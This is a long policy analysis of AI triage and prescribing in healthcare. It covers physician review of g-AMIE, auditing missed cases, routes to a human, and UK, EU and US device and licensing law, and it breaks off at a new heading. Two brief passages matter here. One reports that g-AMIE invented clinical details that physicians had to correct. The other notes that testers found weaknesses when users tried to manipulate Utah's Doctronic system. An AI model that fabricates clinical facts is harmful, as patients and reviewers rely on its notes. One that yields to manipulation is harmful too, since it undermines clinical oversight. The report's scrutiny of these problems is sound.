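Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested prior review with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE. They wanted to avoid the bottleneck caused by needing a GP ready to edit replies or take over the chat, as in services such as Mo. g-AMIE interviews the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or individual advice. A separate LLM agent checks every message for advice before the patient sees it.

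After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no advice until this review is complete.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios by text chat, going through each one once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether g-AMIE or a person had written them, and 19 other physicians judged the results.

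The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. The judges rated the overall quality after review favourably in 68% of g-AMIE's scenarios, compared with 35% for the early-career physicians and 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, though this is a rough estimate because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. If the estimate is right, the same physicians could handle about two-thirds more patients (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67), which is useful but far smaller than the saving from removing the reviewer. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because its notes were longer.

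The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The judges thought the physicians had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43% of scenarios. But the physicians did correct details that g-AMIE had invented, and they often raised the level of care, which matters more for triage than refining a diagnosis. The published results don't show how often patients needed the higher level of care.

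Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, suggest that reviewers could do better with training. The reviewers in this study had no training for the task, which was unfamiliar to them, and said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. The clinicians who took the histories were also working in an unfamiliar way, so the study tells us little about how g-AMIE compares with ordinary care. It provides stronger evidence that a physician's approval does not guarantee a better decision.

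### The question nobody asked

Each g-AMIE scenario had ten red-flag items to cover. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all ten. Still, a typical g-AMIE interview left out three or four items, and a reviewer has to work out whether any of them mattered.

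Catching the system's errors from a summary is very difficult. Suppose software interviews the 52-year-old woman with brown, gritty vomit and writes: "Vomiting since this morning after a curry. No fever. No blood reported." The last sentence is true whether she said no when asked about coffee-ground vomit or the software never asked. Self-care may be the right disposition for the patient the summary describes, so a careful reviewer could approve it without any mistake in reasoning.

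The full transcript helps, but to notice a missing question, the reviewer must compare the conversation with a list of the questions it should contain. Even then, the reviewer cannot learn from the transcript any fact the patient left out, and patients did leave out facts in some of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read.

A clinician reviewing a transcript cannot hear the patient's tone, breathing or hesitation. According to interviews cited in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, Swedish nurses could no longer use these cues to judge urgency after moving to text-based triage.

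Suppose software under-triages 100 patients, 50 because a fact is missing from the record and 50 because the software misjudges facts in the record. If a reviewer catches none of the first 50 and 65% of the second, review catches about a third of the errors. The 65% comes from the dermatology study, where the physicians had already worked out the right answer on their own, so it may be too high for a reviewer who sees the software's answer first.

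A better review screen would list every required question and mark it "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not asked", with the patient's own words beside it. The reviewer could then ring the patient about anything missing. This would take longer, but it would let reviewers catch some of the errors they can't see in a summary.

### What an audit would find

An audit has the further problem that dangerous mistakes are rare. In the earlier made-up example of lower-risk callers, the software made 25 misses in 69,675 discharges, or one in 2,787. If a clinician checks a random 5% of discharges, the service finds one miss in about every 55,700:

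2,787 ÷ 0.05 = 55,740

A clinician who read 5% of all 69,675 discharge records, or about 3,484, would find 1.25 of the 25 misses on average. The chance of finding none is 0.95^25, or about 28%. If the clinician could recognise only half of the misses from the record, that chance would rise to 53%. An audit that found no misses would therefore be weak evidence that the software was safe.

The service can find more misses by choosing which records to read. The table applies four methods to the same 69,675 discharges.

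| Method | Records read | Misses found | Records read per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% sample | 3,484 | 1.25 | 2,787 |
| Targeted 5% sample | 3,484 | 10 | 348 |
| Automated follow-up call to everyone | 2,264 | 16 | about 140 |
| Linked hospital records | 1,045 | 20 | 52 |

Only the first row follows directly from the miss rate. The others depend on assumptions that a service would have to test.

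For the targeted sample, we assume that the riskiest 5% of discharges contain 40% of the misses. These discharges might include people who contacted the service again, took a medicine that the software did not recognise, or gave conflicting answers. For follow-up calls, we assume that 65% of patients answer and that 5% of those say they have got worse, including every missed patient who answers. A clinician then reads only the records of the patients who say they have got worse.

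The last row assumes that 1.5% of discharged patients go to an emergency department, as in the 2001 survey of American nurse-line callers, and that 20 of the 25 missed patients are among them. Linked records can reveal an error even when the triage record looks correct, but usually later than a next-morning follow-up call would.

Zeltzer and colleagues used targeted sampling. They sent all 199 visits in which the software and the physician disagreed for expert review, but only 85 of the 262 in which they agreed. In the analysis, they counted each of the 85 as about three visits so that the results still described the whole group. Each review took about 20 minutes. At that rate, the random sample in the table would take about 1,160 hours to review, and the linked-record review would take about 350.

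A service that discharges patients automatically has no physician's decision to compare with the software's. It could run a second triage program on each record and audit the disagreements, although both programs would miss any fact that nobody had recorded. It should also audit a small random sample of records, because a targeted audit covers only the cases where the service already expects errors.

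### When is review worth having?

Services have good reasons to keep a clinician involved even if clinicians miss many errors. A named professional takes responsibility for the decision and can explain it to the patient, whether or not the law requires this. A clinician may also recognise an unusual illness that the software's rules don't cover, especially if they can speak to the patient. Developers can also learn from each correction where the software went wrong, if the service records the reason and later checks whether the clinician was right.

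Against this, review takes staff time and makes patients wait. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models a connection between the two problems: how much clinicians rely on an algorithm affects how fast they work, and therefore how long patients queue. A standard queueing formula shows how strong the effect can be. For one reviewer, with cases arriving at random and varying in length:

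average time until a decision = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can finish per hour − cases arriving per hour)

Suppose 18 cases arrive each hour. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can finish 20 an hour, and the average patient waits half an hour. If the reviewer spends two minutes on each, capacity rises to 30 an hour and the average wait falls to five minutes. This difference puts reviewers under heavy pressure to skim.

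A cursory review can be worse than none if managers rely on it to justify using less accurate software. Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose 1,000 callers need urgent care and the software correctly identifies 950. A reviewer who catches a third of the 50 misses helps about 17 people. If the same reviewer wrongly downgrades 2% of the 950, 19 others lose the urgent care they needed, so about two more people miss urgent care than if there had been no review.

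A sensible rule, similar to Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's advice to nurses, would let reviewers raise the urgency freely but lower it only after speaking to the patient. This would leave more over-triage uncorrected, but it would stop a hurried reviewer from undoing a correct emergency referral.

A service can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding invented cases with known errors to their queue, much as the trials did. This would be much faster than waiting for real misses. Some of the invented cases should leave out an important question, because mistakes planted in the final advice would test only the errors that a reviewer can see. The service should tell reviewers that it runs these tests.

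## How should a patient be able to reach a human?

Clinician review helps only patients whose cases reach a clinician. Some patients don't want to use the software, some can't, and some disagree with the disposition it gives them. They may need a person before, during or after the automated assessment, and a service has to provide for each of these differently.

A caller who refuses automated triage at the start needs a complete assessment from a person. The software needs to do little more than offer the choice before it asks about symptoms, but the staffing can be expensive. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports that 32% of people in England would not be happy to receive AI-generated advice on non-urgent care through the NHS App. If 32% of 1,000 callers refused, nurses working at the Colorado rate of six calls an hour would need about 53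 hours to assess them, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. People don't always act on their survey answers, but a service that staffs its phones for only a handful of refusals may leave those callers in a long queue.

Switching to a human midway is harder to provide for, because requests come at unpredictable times and the nurse has to take over a half-finished conversation. The caller may need something the software can't record, like the patient of The Groves whose form had no space for a blood pressure check. *Digital first primary care in NHS England* notes that patients may struggle to fit changing symptoms into a structured form.

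A patient who wants to contest a disposition needs to reach a clinician with the authority to change it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, says that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent. In triage, timely may mean within the hour, for example if the software has given someone with abdominal pain an appointment in three days. The software has to keep the whole conversation and the reason for the disposition. The clinician should also speak to the patient, because rereading the same summary is likely to lead to the same mistake.

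### What should happen on the call?

The software should identify itself as automated before it asks any questions, since a caller may not be able to tell from the voice. The same message can explain how to reach a human: "This is an automated service. You can ask for a nurse or press zero at any time."

Callers need to be able to ask for a human either by pressing a key or by speaking. A keypad works when the line is noisy or the speech recogniser can't understand an accent, while a spoken request suits someone who is holding a baby or can't see the keys. The request also has to work in the middle of a question. Voice agents often fail to follow a changed request, so it would be safer to detect "nurse", "person" or a pressed zero with a separate fixed rule than to rely on the LLM. The software shouldn't argue or ask the caller to try one more question. It should delay the transfer only to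 tell a caller who has already described an emergency to call an ambulance.

The nurse should receive the answers already given so that the caller doesn't have to start again. But speech recognition can turn "no fever" into "fever", and some callers may ask for a person because the software kept getting their answers wrong. The nurse therefore needs to see the caller's own words beside each answer, and should ask the red-flag questions again.

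Callers who try the software before asking for a person should not have to wait longer than those who ask immediately. Suppose the queue for a nurse is ten minutes long, and a man asks for one after six minutes with the software. If he joins the back of the queue, he reaches a nurse after 16 minutes, when he would have waited only ten if he had refused the software at once. Regular users will learn to refuse it immediately, and others will stay with software they don't trust because leaving takes too long. The service can avoid this by holding a place in the queue for every caller from the start of the call. The man would then wait four more minutes, or less if his answers suggested something urgent.

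Some callers need a transfer without having to ask. A simple rule is to transfer anyone whose replies the software fails to interpret twice on the same question. If it fails on 10% of one caller's replies and 30% of another's, and the failures are independent, then over ten questions the first caller has about a 10% chance of being transferred and the second about 61%. The second caller is more likely to have a strong accent or a speech impairment, so any extra wait after a transfer would fall mostly on people whom the software already serves badly.

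Crying, confusion, long silences and audible breathlessness should also trigger a transfer. A system that gives its LLM only a transcript will miss some of these, so it needs a separate check of the audio. False alarms will take up some nurse time but do callers little harm.

At night there may be no nurse to transfer to. The software should tell patients this at the start, give the number of a service that is open, and offer a callback at a stated time. NHS 111 online offers a nurse callback when the user's answers indicate a need for one, and other users can still ring the 111 telephone line. A smaller service without such a line would have to arrange cover with another provider or close its automated assessment when its staff go home. If a patient's answers require a clinician and none is on duty, the service must not advise self-care instead. It should direct the patient to the nearest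 open service, even if that means some over-triage.

### Who can't use the software?

Being offline is the most obvious barrier to using an app. *Fair Access to Healthcare in a Digital World* (2026), by the British think tank Demos, estimates that around 270,000 people in London are entirely offline, and that another two million make very little use of digital services.

Wade, a trade unionist in Birmingham, cites research by the charity Age UK showing that about 2.4 million older people use the internet less than once a month or not at all, 1.6 million have no mobile phone, and the equivalent of 4.3 million have no smartphone. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that an automated telephone line could reach many people an app cannot, because anyone with a landline can ring it. However, it would exclude others, such as deaf patients or those whose speech is slurred after a stroke,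 who may find it much easier to type.

Some people who have a smartphone and an internet connection still can't use a triage tool. Shaw and colleagues list limited digital literacy, language, disability, unstable internet access and complex social circumstances as barriers that often overlap. Even confident users encounter forms that time out or ask questions in an illogical order, and some patients struggle to use a screen because of poor eyesight or stiff hands. People with the greatest need for care may therefore benefit least from digital access, which researchers call the "digital inverse care law".

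Automation can also help some patients who find the ordinary route difficult. Shaw and colleagues mention that software can work in several languages and that some patients may find it easier to discuss a sensitive problem with a machine. A woman who speaks only Romanian might complete an automated assessment without waiting for an interpreter, but if she then asks for a nurse, she needs one who speaks Romanian or has an interpreter on the line.

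The people who face these barriers are often missing from the research. For example, the AMIE study and the ESTEEM trial both excluded some patients because of language, so their results may not apply to those patients.

Most of the unfinished AMIE chats ended because of technical faults or departures from the study's protocol, so the dropout rate is a poor measure of how many people disliked the software. A live service should record whether each incomplete contact ended with a request for a person, a fault or a silent hang-up, and compare the rates by age, language and disability. A high rate of silent hang-ups among older callers would suggest that they can't work out how to reach a person.

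### What do patients say they want?

Many people would accept automation for minor problems, but a large minority always want a clinician involved. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 2,093 adults when, if ever, they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them. The most common answer was never (36%). Another 27% would accept it for minor or non-urgent conditions only, and 16% would accept it where it would greatly reduce waiting times. People could choose more than one circumstance, so these shares overlap.

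In the same survey, 47% of people aged 65 and over said that a professional must always review AI decisions, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24. But the youngest group was the most opposed to the NHS using AI to help with clinical decisions, at 49% compared with 36% of the over-65s. A service that let only older patients reach a human would overlook younger patients who also want to.

The Health Foundation surveyed 8,000 people between July and October 2025. It told half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody would. Support was markedly lower in the second group, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Forced to choose, 55% preferred always getting health advice from a person, and 45% preferred getting it as quickly as possible.

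Willingness to use AI advice in the NHS App also varied by social group. In the group that includes casual workers and unemployed people, 35% would be happy to use it and 36% would not.

Both surveys recruited nearly everyone online. The Health Foundation added 240 people at risk of digital exclusion by telephone, but they made up only 3% of its sample. Both surveys therefore probably understate how many patients would refuse an app. They also asked about imagined situations, in which choosing a person meant no extra wait. Someone who prefers a nurse in a survey may choose the software when the alternative is 40 minutes on hold. Of the people in the King's survey who had used AI chatbots for health, 25% gave long waits for NHS services as one of their reasons.

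People may prefer a human even when they expect the human to be less accurate. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of patients' consent before surgery, all three groups preferred poorer information from a doctor to better information from AI alone. The preference may be weaker in triage, since deciding what to do about a sore throat matters much less than deciding whether to have surgery. Still, proof that the software is accurate won't persuade everyone to use it.

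Patients also want to be told when AI is used and to be able to refuse it. The King's survey asked about four uses of AI in the NHS, including a tool that ranks how urgently patients need to be seen. For each use, between 58% and 63% thought the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out. The survey report also cites a Patients Association finding that only 10% of patients say they were clearly told when AI was part of their care.

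### Will the telephone still be there?

NHS England has promised that patients will still be able to contact their GP practice by traditional methods as well as through the App's triage tool. The health secretary, James Murray, calls the tool an alternative to phoning a GP, not a replacement, according to UKNIP, a small news site. But the government says in its ten-year plan that the App will become "a full front door to the entire NHS", Pulse reports. The two statements are compatible only if the telephone remains as good a way to reach the NHS as the App.

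In an interview reported in LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, Murray argued that access to staff by phone will improve, because when willing patients use the App, staff have more time for those who prefer to call. He said digital processes at the tax authority had similarly freed staff to help vulnerable people and those with complicated affairs.

The argument is sound as long as the practice keeps its telephone staff. The queueing formula used earlier for clinicians who review cases gives a rough estimate of the effect of cutting those staff. For example, a practice might receive 50 calls an hour and have enough staff to handle 60.

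| | Calls arriving per hour | Calls staff can finish per hour | Average time to finish a call, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the App | 50 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| App takes 30% of calls, same staff | 35 | 60 | 2.4 minutes |
| App takes 30% of calls, 30% fewer staff | 35 | 42 | 8.6 minutes |

If the practice keeps all its staff when calls fall, people who phone get through much faster. If it cuts staff in proportion to the fall, callers wait longer than they did before the App, even though each staff member takes as many calls as before. This is because a smaller team is less likely to have someone free when several people ring at once.

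The Sussex pilot can't show which of these happened. Murray told LBC that the pilot cut the volume of calls by about a third, but NHS England reported a 29% fall in the number of people queuing, which is a different measure. On the busy line in the table, about 5% fewer calls would shorten the queue by 29%.

The promise also covers only how patients make contact. If App users can book at midnight, few of the day's appointments may be left when the phone lines open at eight. A practice could prevent this by reserving some appointments for callers, or by having receptionists enter callers' answers into the same triage tool.

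Patient groups doubt that the alternatives will survive, or that the tool suits everyone. According to Wade, Age UK presented a petition with 173,949 signatures to Downing Street asking the government to guarantee offline public services, particularly in the NHS. Demos calls for other routes to stay open to patients without digital access. Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, which campaigns for older people, warned in the UKNIP report that patients in pain or confusion might misreport their symptoms. Keeping a telephone line open wouldn't resolve this safety concern, because a confused patient may still choose the App.

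A telephone line also does little for people who have given up on calling. The Health Foundation's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern* (2026) reports that 48% of people had delayed or avoided contacting their practice in the previous year. NHS England could make its promise testable by setting a maximum wait for callers and publishing how long callers and App users each wait for an appointment.

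### What rights does a patient have?

British data protection law gives patients a right to a human in some cases. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the rule on automated decisions, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", but much of the ban remains for decisions that use health data.

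The restriction applies to decisions that are both solely automated and significant. A decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, and significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly important one. If such a decision relies even partly on health data, a service can make it only if the patient has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or if a contract or a law provides a basis for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data. The service must then tell the patient about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

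Triage always uses health data, so whether the restriction applies depends on the other two tests. Smart Triage probably meets both when it books an appointment without staff, because nobody takes part in the decision and a three-day wait can matter a great deal to someone who is ill. Self-care advice from a symptom checker is a less clear case, because the user can ignore it and ring the surgery. The Act doesn't say how important an effect must be, though ministers can define this by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

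The restriction doesn't apply to an app that sends every case to a clinician first, provided the clinician's review is meaningful. LOTI and Shoosmiths say the review must be more than a token gesture. A clinician who approves each summary in a few seconds would struggle to meet that standard, especially since doctors often accept wrong advice in experiments. If the review does count, the patient loses these particular rights. The King's report notes that the NHS doesn't have to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians deliver care, although most of the public would like one.

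A service that relies on consent needs a real alternative for patients who refuse, because consent is hardly free if the only other choice is no care. It must also ask for consent to use each source of information, since permission to process a caller's answers wouldn't cover looking up his medicines in his GP record.

The European Union still has the older kind of rule. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with certain exceptions, and gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Because the UK kept its restriction for health data, the two systems treat automated triage in much the same way, and in both it is unclear which dispositions count as significant.

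The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) instead regulates what health facilities tell patients, without restricting the decision. If a clinic, doctor's office or other health facility uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information, each communication must carry a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*.

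The law would normally cover an LLM that discusses a caller's symptoms for a Californian clinic. It would not cover a fixed question tree, which generates nothing, or a message that only confirms an appointment time. According to Duane Morris' *California passes novel law governing generative AI healthcare*, the law names particular kinds of provider. A chatbot that a technology company offers directly to the public therefore seems to be outside it.

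The duty also doesn't apply if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the communication. A service whose clinicians review messages before they go out can therefore send an AI-written disposition without mentioning AI or explaining how to reach a person. The exemption treats a reviewed message as the clinician's own, but physicians reviewing g-AMIE's messages often failed to edit them properly. A live telephone call can't qualify, because nobody can review a spoken reply before the caller hears it.

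AB 3030 requires instructions for contacting a human, but the duty, as the bill describes it, sets no limit on how long the human may take to answer. Listing a phone number that nobody answers could therefore satisfy the wording without helping the patient.

### The patient who doesn't ask

All these routes depend on the patient wanting to speak to a human, and a patient whom the software has wrongly reassured has no reason to want that. The woman whose heart attack felt like indigestion could have pressed zero at any time. But she had heard that an antacid would help, which was probably what she hoped to hear, so it wouldn't have occurred to her to ask for a human.

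In the King's survey, 21% of people who had used AI chatbots for health advice said they had decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response. Many of them were probably right, since plenty of complaints don't need professional care, but neither they nor the researchers could tell which of them were wrong.

In the earlier example, 25 of the 69,675 patients discharged by the software needed urgent care. If 5% of discharged patients ask to speak to a nurse, and these 25 ask as often as everyone else, probably only one of them will reach a nurse. They may ask more often because they feel worse, or less often because they believe the software's advice that the symptom is harmless. To protect even half of them this way, about 12 would have to distrust the advice enough to ask for a nurse.

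A more active offer, such as "Would you like a nurse to check this before you go?", is easy to add and would lead more patients to accept. It would probably attract worried patients more than falsely reassured ones. Making a nurse easy to reach therefore does not justify relaxing the rules that send a patient to a clinician because of a red flag, a risky medicine or an unanswered question, since those rules work whether or not the patient is worried.

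Few patients may ask for a human because the software gave them good advice, because they couldn't find how to ask, or because they believed advice that was wrong, so a low number of requests doesn't prove that the software is safe. To tell these explanations apart, the service has to find out what happened to the patients who never asked.

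## What does the law allow, and who is liable for a wrong decision?

Device law controls what a company may sell, and licensing law controls who may practise medicine or nursing. If a triage decision harms a patient, courts apply negligence and product liability law. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for instruments and people, so some apply to triage software better than others.

### What makes triage software a medical device?

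In the United States, Britain and the European Union, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. A program that records "sore throat" and offers the next free appointment is only a booking tool. If it also works out from the patient's answers that the appointment can wait three days, it is probably a device, because it is assessing the patient.

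In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that checking a patient's details for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses makes software a medical device, even if the software does not act on the body.

American law also depends heavily on who the user is. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised in January. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describe, there are four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

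- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines
- it supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one
- the professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software

Software that directs patients to care fails the third criterion, because a patient is not a health professional. CITI Program, a training company, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

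Software for a triage nurse might meet all four. ALLMTS shows which guideline question determined the disposition, so a nurse can check it, which she couldn't do with a bare urgency score. But software that supports time-critical decisions remains a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, partly because clinicians in a hurry are more likely to over-rely on it. This is a problem for triage software because it has to check every sore-throat call for a closing airway, which is time-critical even though sore throats rarely are.

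In January, FDA loosened its rule on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It previously treated such software as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This may not help triage software much, since experienced clinicians often disagree about the right disposition.

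FDA's separate policy on mobile medical apps lists functions that may meet the definition of a device but that the agency does not intend to regulate actively. One is software that takes a user through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends the most suitable type of health care facility. This describes an ordinary web triage form for patients. It is less clear whether it covers an LLM that makes up its own questions, or advice to stay at home, which doesn't recommend a facility.

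### General-purpose chatbots

A company can keep a general-purpose chatbot outside medical device law by not offering it for a medical purpose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* says that FDA's January guidance on decision support and its companion guidance on general wellness address AI "chatbots". The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. That would include a chatbot that suggests a bedtime, but not one that tells someone with chest pain that they can wait a few days before seeking care.

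FDA can infer a product's intended use from its advertising and design, even if the product carries a disclaimer. Even so, a chatbot that gives triage advice when asked may face less regulation than a narrow product whose maker openly calls it triage software. That gives makers a reason to be vague about what their products are for, which is bad for patients.

### Can software practise medicine?

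The FDA regulates products, while each state decides who may practise medicine or nursing. Most state laws assume that the licence holder is a human, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, and some states have passed new laws to keep licences limited to humans. A licensed nurse can follow a protocol on a screen without raising a licensing problem, but software that advises a patient without a clinician has no licence.

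The legal risk therefore depends on the task. Automated discharge is riskier than automated routing, because telling a caller which clinic is open is not practising medicine, while telling her that her symptoms don't need a doctor is much closer to a diagnosis. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) counts about 40 states with laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care. Some of these laws, like California's AB 3030, cover disclosure rather than whether software may practise medicine.

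### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division can agree not to enforce particular licensing rules against a named company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The office's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic may renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and may not change the dose.

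The patient proves his identity and uploads a photo of his pill bottle or its label, and the system checks a prescription database for anything more recent. The patient then answers questions about how well the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests he should have had. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise a physician takes over. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

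*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports 190 permitted drugs and a $4 fee. The list includes common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled drugs, such as opioids. Becker's also reports that it excludes pain management drugs, but ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers are on the list.

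The original agreement required physicians to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first step stricter, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions before the office will consider ending prior review for that group. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

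Reviewing each group separately is sensible, but 250 prescriptions is a small sample. Even if none contained a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, after five months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and 69% of its escalations. The equivalent figures per 1,000 requests are below.

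| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

In the 87 cases, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious, which takes extra time but is fairly safe. The 65 cases matter more because the physician wanted further information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. Without prior review, those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy before a physician saw them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This makes the 65 cases less alarming, though it doesn't establish who was right.

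About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal, so this is weak evidence about what would happen without one. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

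### Objections to the pilot

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused, noting that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. It then considered, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

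*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026) reports that board chair Alan Smith, speaking for himself, asked who would be liable for a bad refill. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor cited by TechTarget, also found the contract unclear on this point. The state has since updated the terms to clarify liability. Its current rules require each company to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and patients keep their right to sue.

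Under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The office is therefore not quite right when it tells the public that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". A patient could still sue the named physician for malpractice.

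Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether such software is a device that needed FDA's permission. FDA has not settled the question, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. FDA could change that policy after a company has come to rely on it.

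### From refills to new complaints

Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office must make a new decision for it to continue. The state has approved other pilots. Legion Health and August AI also renew existing prescriptions, Legion for psychiatric drugs, and Expect Fitness plans exercises for pelvic floor problems. The state has also made agreements with two health systems for future pilots. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outside evaluators are joining the programme.

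Nolla Health's pilot is the closest to triage because its software assesses a new complaint. The software grades acne from photographs of the patient's face and selects a cream or other topical treatment from a fixed list. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state says two physicians check every prescription at first, but ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one.

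To move on to retrospective review, Nolla's software has to match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never let through a patient its rules should have stopped. Doctronic's 91% agreement would not meet the 95% requirement. A severe adverse event would return Nolla's patients to full physician review.

None of these agreements covers a general triage line, and the state has kept emergency and acute care out of the pilots. A renewal starts with a known diagnosis and a drug the patient already takes, and even acne is a far easier starting point than "my stomach hurts". Good results in Utah would therefore not show that software can safely triage new symptoms.

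### British device and safety rules

Great Britain still uses medical device regulations from 2002, which follow older EU law. They sort devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). The maker of an ordinary class I device declares for itself that the product meets the requirements, then registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Higher classes need an assessment by an outside body. NHS Pathways is in class I, even though its questions determine whether a caller gets an ambulance.

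The government said in 2022 that it would move much medical software into higher risk classes, depending on how serious the patient's condition is and how strongly the software influences care. For triage software, this would mean an outside check before sale. The MHRA has already tightened the rules that apply after sale, requiring makers to follow stricter monitoring and incident reporting since June 2025. It also set up a national commission that year to recommend how to regulate AI in health care, including how to divide responsibility among makers, providers and clinicians.

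Software for the NHS in England must also meet two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Both must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer.

If the speech recogniser transcribes a caller's "carbimazole" as another word, the maker should have foreseen this under DCB0129 and made the software treat an unrecognised medicine as unknown. Under DCB0160, the practice should have made sure that a clinician picks up the calls the software then escalates. Neither standard requires an outside body to approve the safety case, which is a weakness because a good deal then depends on how thorough each safety officer is.

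The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates care providers in England, not their software. A company that runs a remote triage service may need to register with the CQC, but one that only sells software to GP practices generally doesn't. The practice remains answerable to the CQC for its patients' care, and would find it hard to defend using software if it had no DCB0160 safety case for it.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a sore throat?

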